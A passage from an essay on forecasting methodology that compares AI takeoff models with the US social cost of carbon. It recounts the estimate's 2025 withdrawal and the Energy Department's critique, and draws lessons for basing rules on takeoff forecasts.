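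Excluding insiders would be a mistake, though. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that some company researchers it respected kept predicting earlier dates for automated AI research than its own. It gave these predictions little weight, and its own dates then moved towards them. The superforecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics had no stake in the companies, so independence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

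Relying on outside forecasters doesn't prevent the groupthink that Tol feared among climate economists, because they also form a small community. The Redwood researcher, for example, thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Panels for structured expert judgment should include insiders, report the insiders' answers separately, and base test questions on experiments that the companies don't run.

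### The American withdrawal of the social cost of carbon

US agencies have used estimates of the social cost of carbon and other greenhouse gases to analyse proposed actions since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). This forced the government to choose a figure, document it and defend it in court, which made the models' weaknesses a public matter. Takeoff estimates have no comparable legal use. Takeoff modellers can publish several results without reconciling them, but no judge or agency makes them explain their choices.

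The legal use also made the estimate a target. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order citing "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science" in the calculation. The order disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its guidance. Nine days later the Department of Transportation barred its staff from using the estimates, according to the Sabin Center's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that the government would no longer maintain a uniform estimate. His guidance revoked the previous administration's value of $190 per ton, according to Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025).

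Clark instructed agencies to consider emissions only as far as a statute plainly requires. He told them not to put a money value on the harm even when a court requires them to count the tonnes emitted, because the uncertainties are "too great". He listed eight uncertainties, including the economic effects of warming, future growth and population, new technology and the discount rate. The models' builders have admitted nearly all of these for years, but he included one they never conceded, which is whether greenhouse gases from human activity are changing the climate at all.

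Clark had a reasonable point that adding highly uncertain figures to better-known costs can make the total look more precise than it is. An agency can deal with that by showing the uncertain part as a range. Leaving it out has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero, which a federal appeals court rejected in 2008. Clark anticipated such rulings and told agencies to consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", a doctrine under which the government declines to follow an appeals court's reasoning in other cases. The economist Michael Greenstone, who helped establish the social cost of carbon in federal policy, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide decisions.

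Clark also wanted agencies, where the law allows, to count only harm within the United States. In January, Kopits and colleagues had estimated that harm at $31 to $85 per tonne emitted in 2030, even with many kinds of damage left out.

The Energy Department chapter makes more detailed use of the modellers' admissions. It calls the social cost of carbon a set of "if-then" statements, much as Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts. It lists the allowances that Barrage and Nordhaus added by judgment and comments that the higher result is no surprise. It cites the 25% that tipping points add in Dietz and colleagues' study as evidence that they matter little, although Dietz and colleagues consider their figure probably too low. Each passage relies on something the modellers disclosed so that readers could judge it.

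The chapter also misreads one of the ranges. In the study by Newell and his co-authors, the 95% interval for the effect of very high emissions on economic output in 2100 runs from −86% to +388%, and the chapter concludes that the effect is probably positive. But these figures come from growth rates that compound over many decades, so the two ends should be compared by ratio. Output at 83% of the baseline is about six times the low end (14%) and about a sixth of the high end (488%). If the uncertainty is symmetrical in growth rates, the central estimate is therefore a loss of about 17%.

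The modellers' candour about uncertainty probably did not lose them the policy. The President condemned the calculation in a January order, before Clark set out the list of uncertainties in May. When the EPA announced that it would revisit the estimate, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, objected to the "major costs" of the policies the estimate had supported. Models presented with more confidence would have supported the same policies and probably met the same opposition.

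Takeoff modellers can expect similar treatment if a government ever bases a rule on their work. The AI Futures Project has written that nobody should completely trust its model or any other, and a lawyer challenging such a rule would surely quote that. Deleting the sentence would not help much, since outsiders have already found the errors that matter. A rule would be easier to defend if it relied on a threshold. In the earlier example, preparing was the better choice if the chance of a fast takeoff was above 22%, so a challenger would have to show that the true chance is below that.
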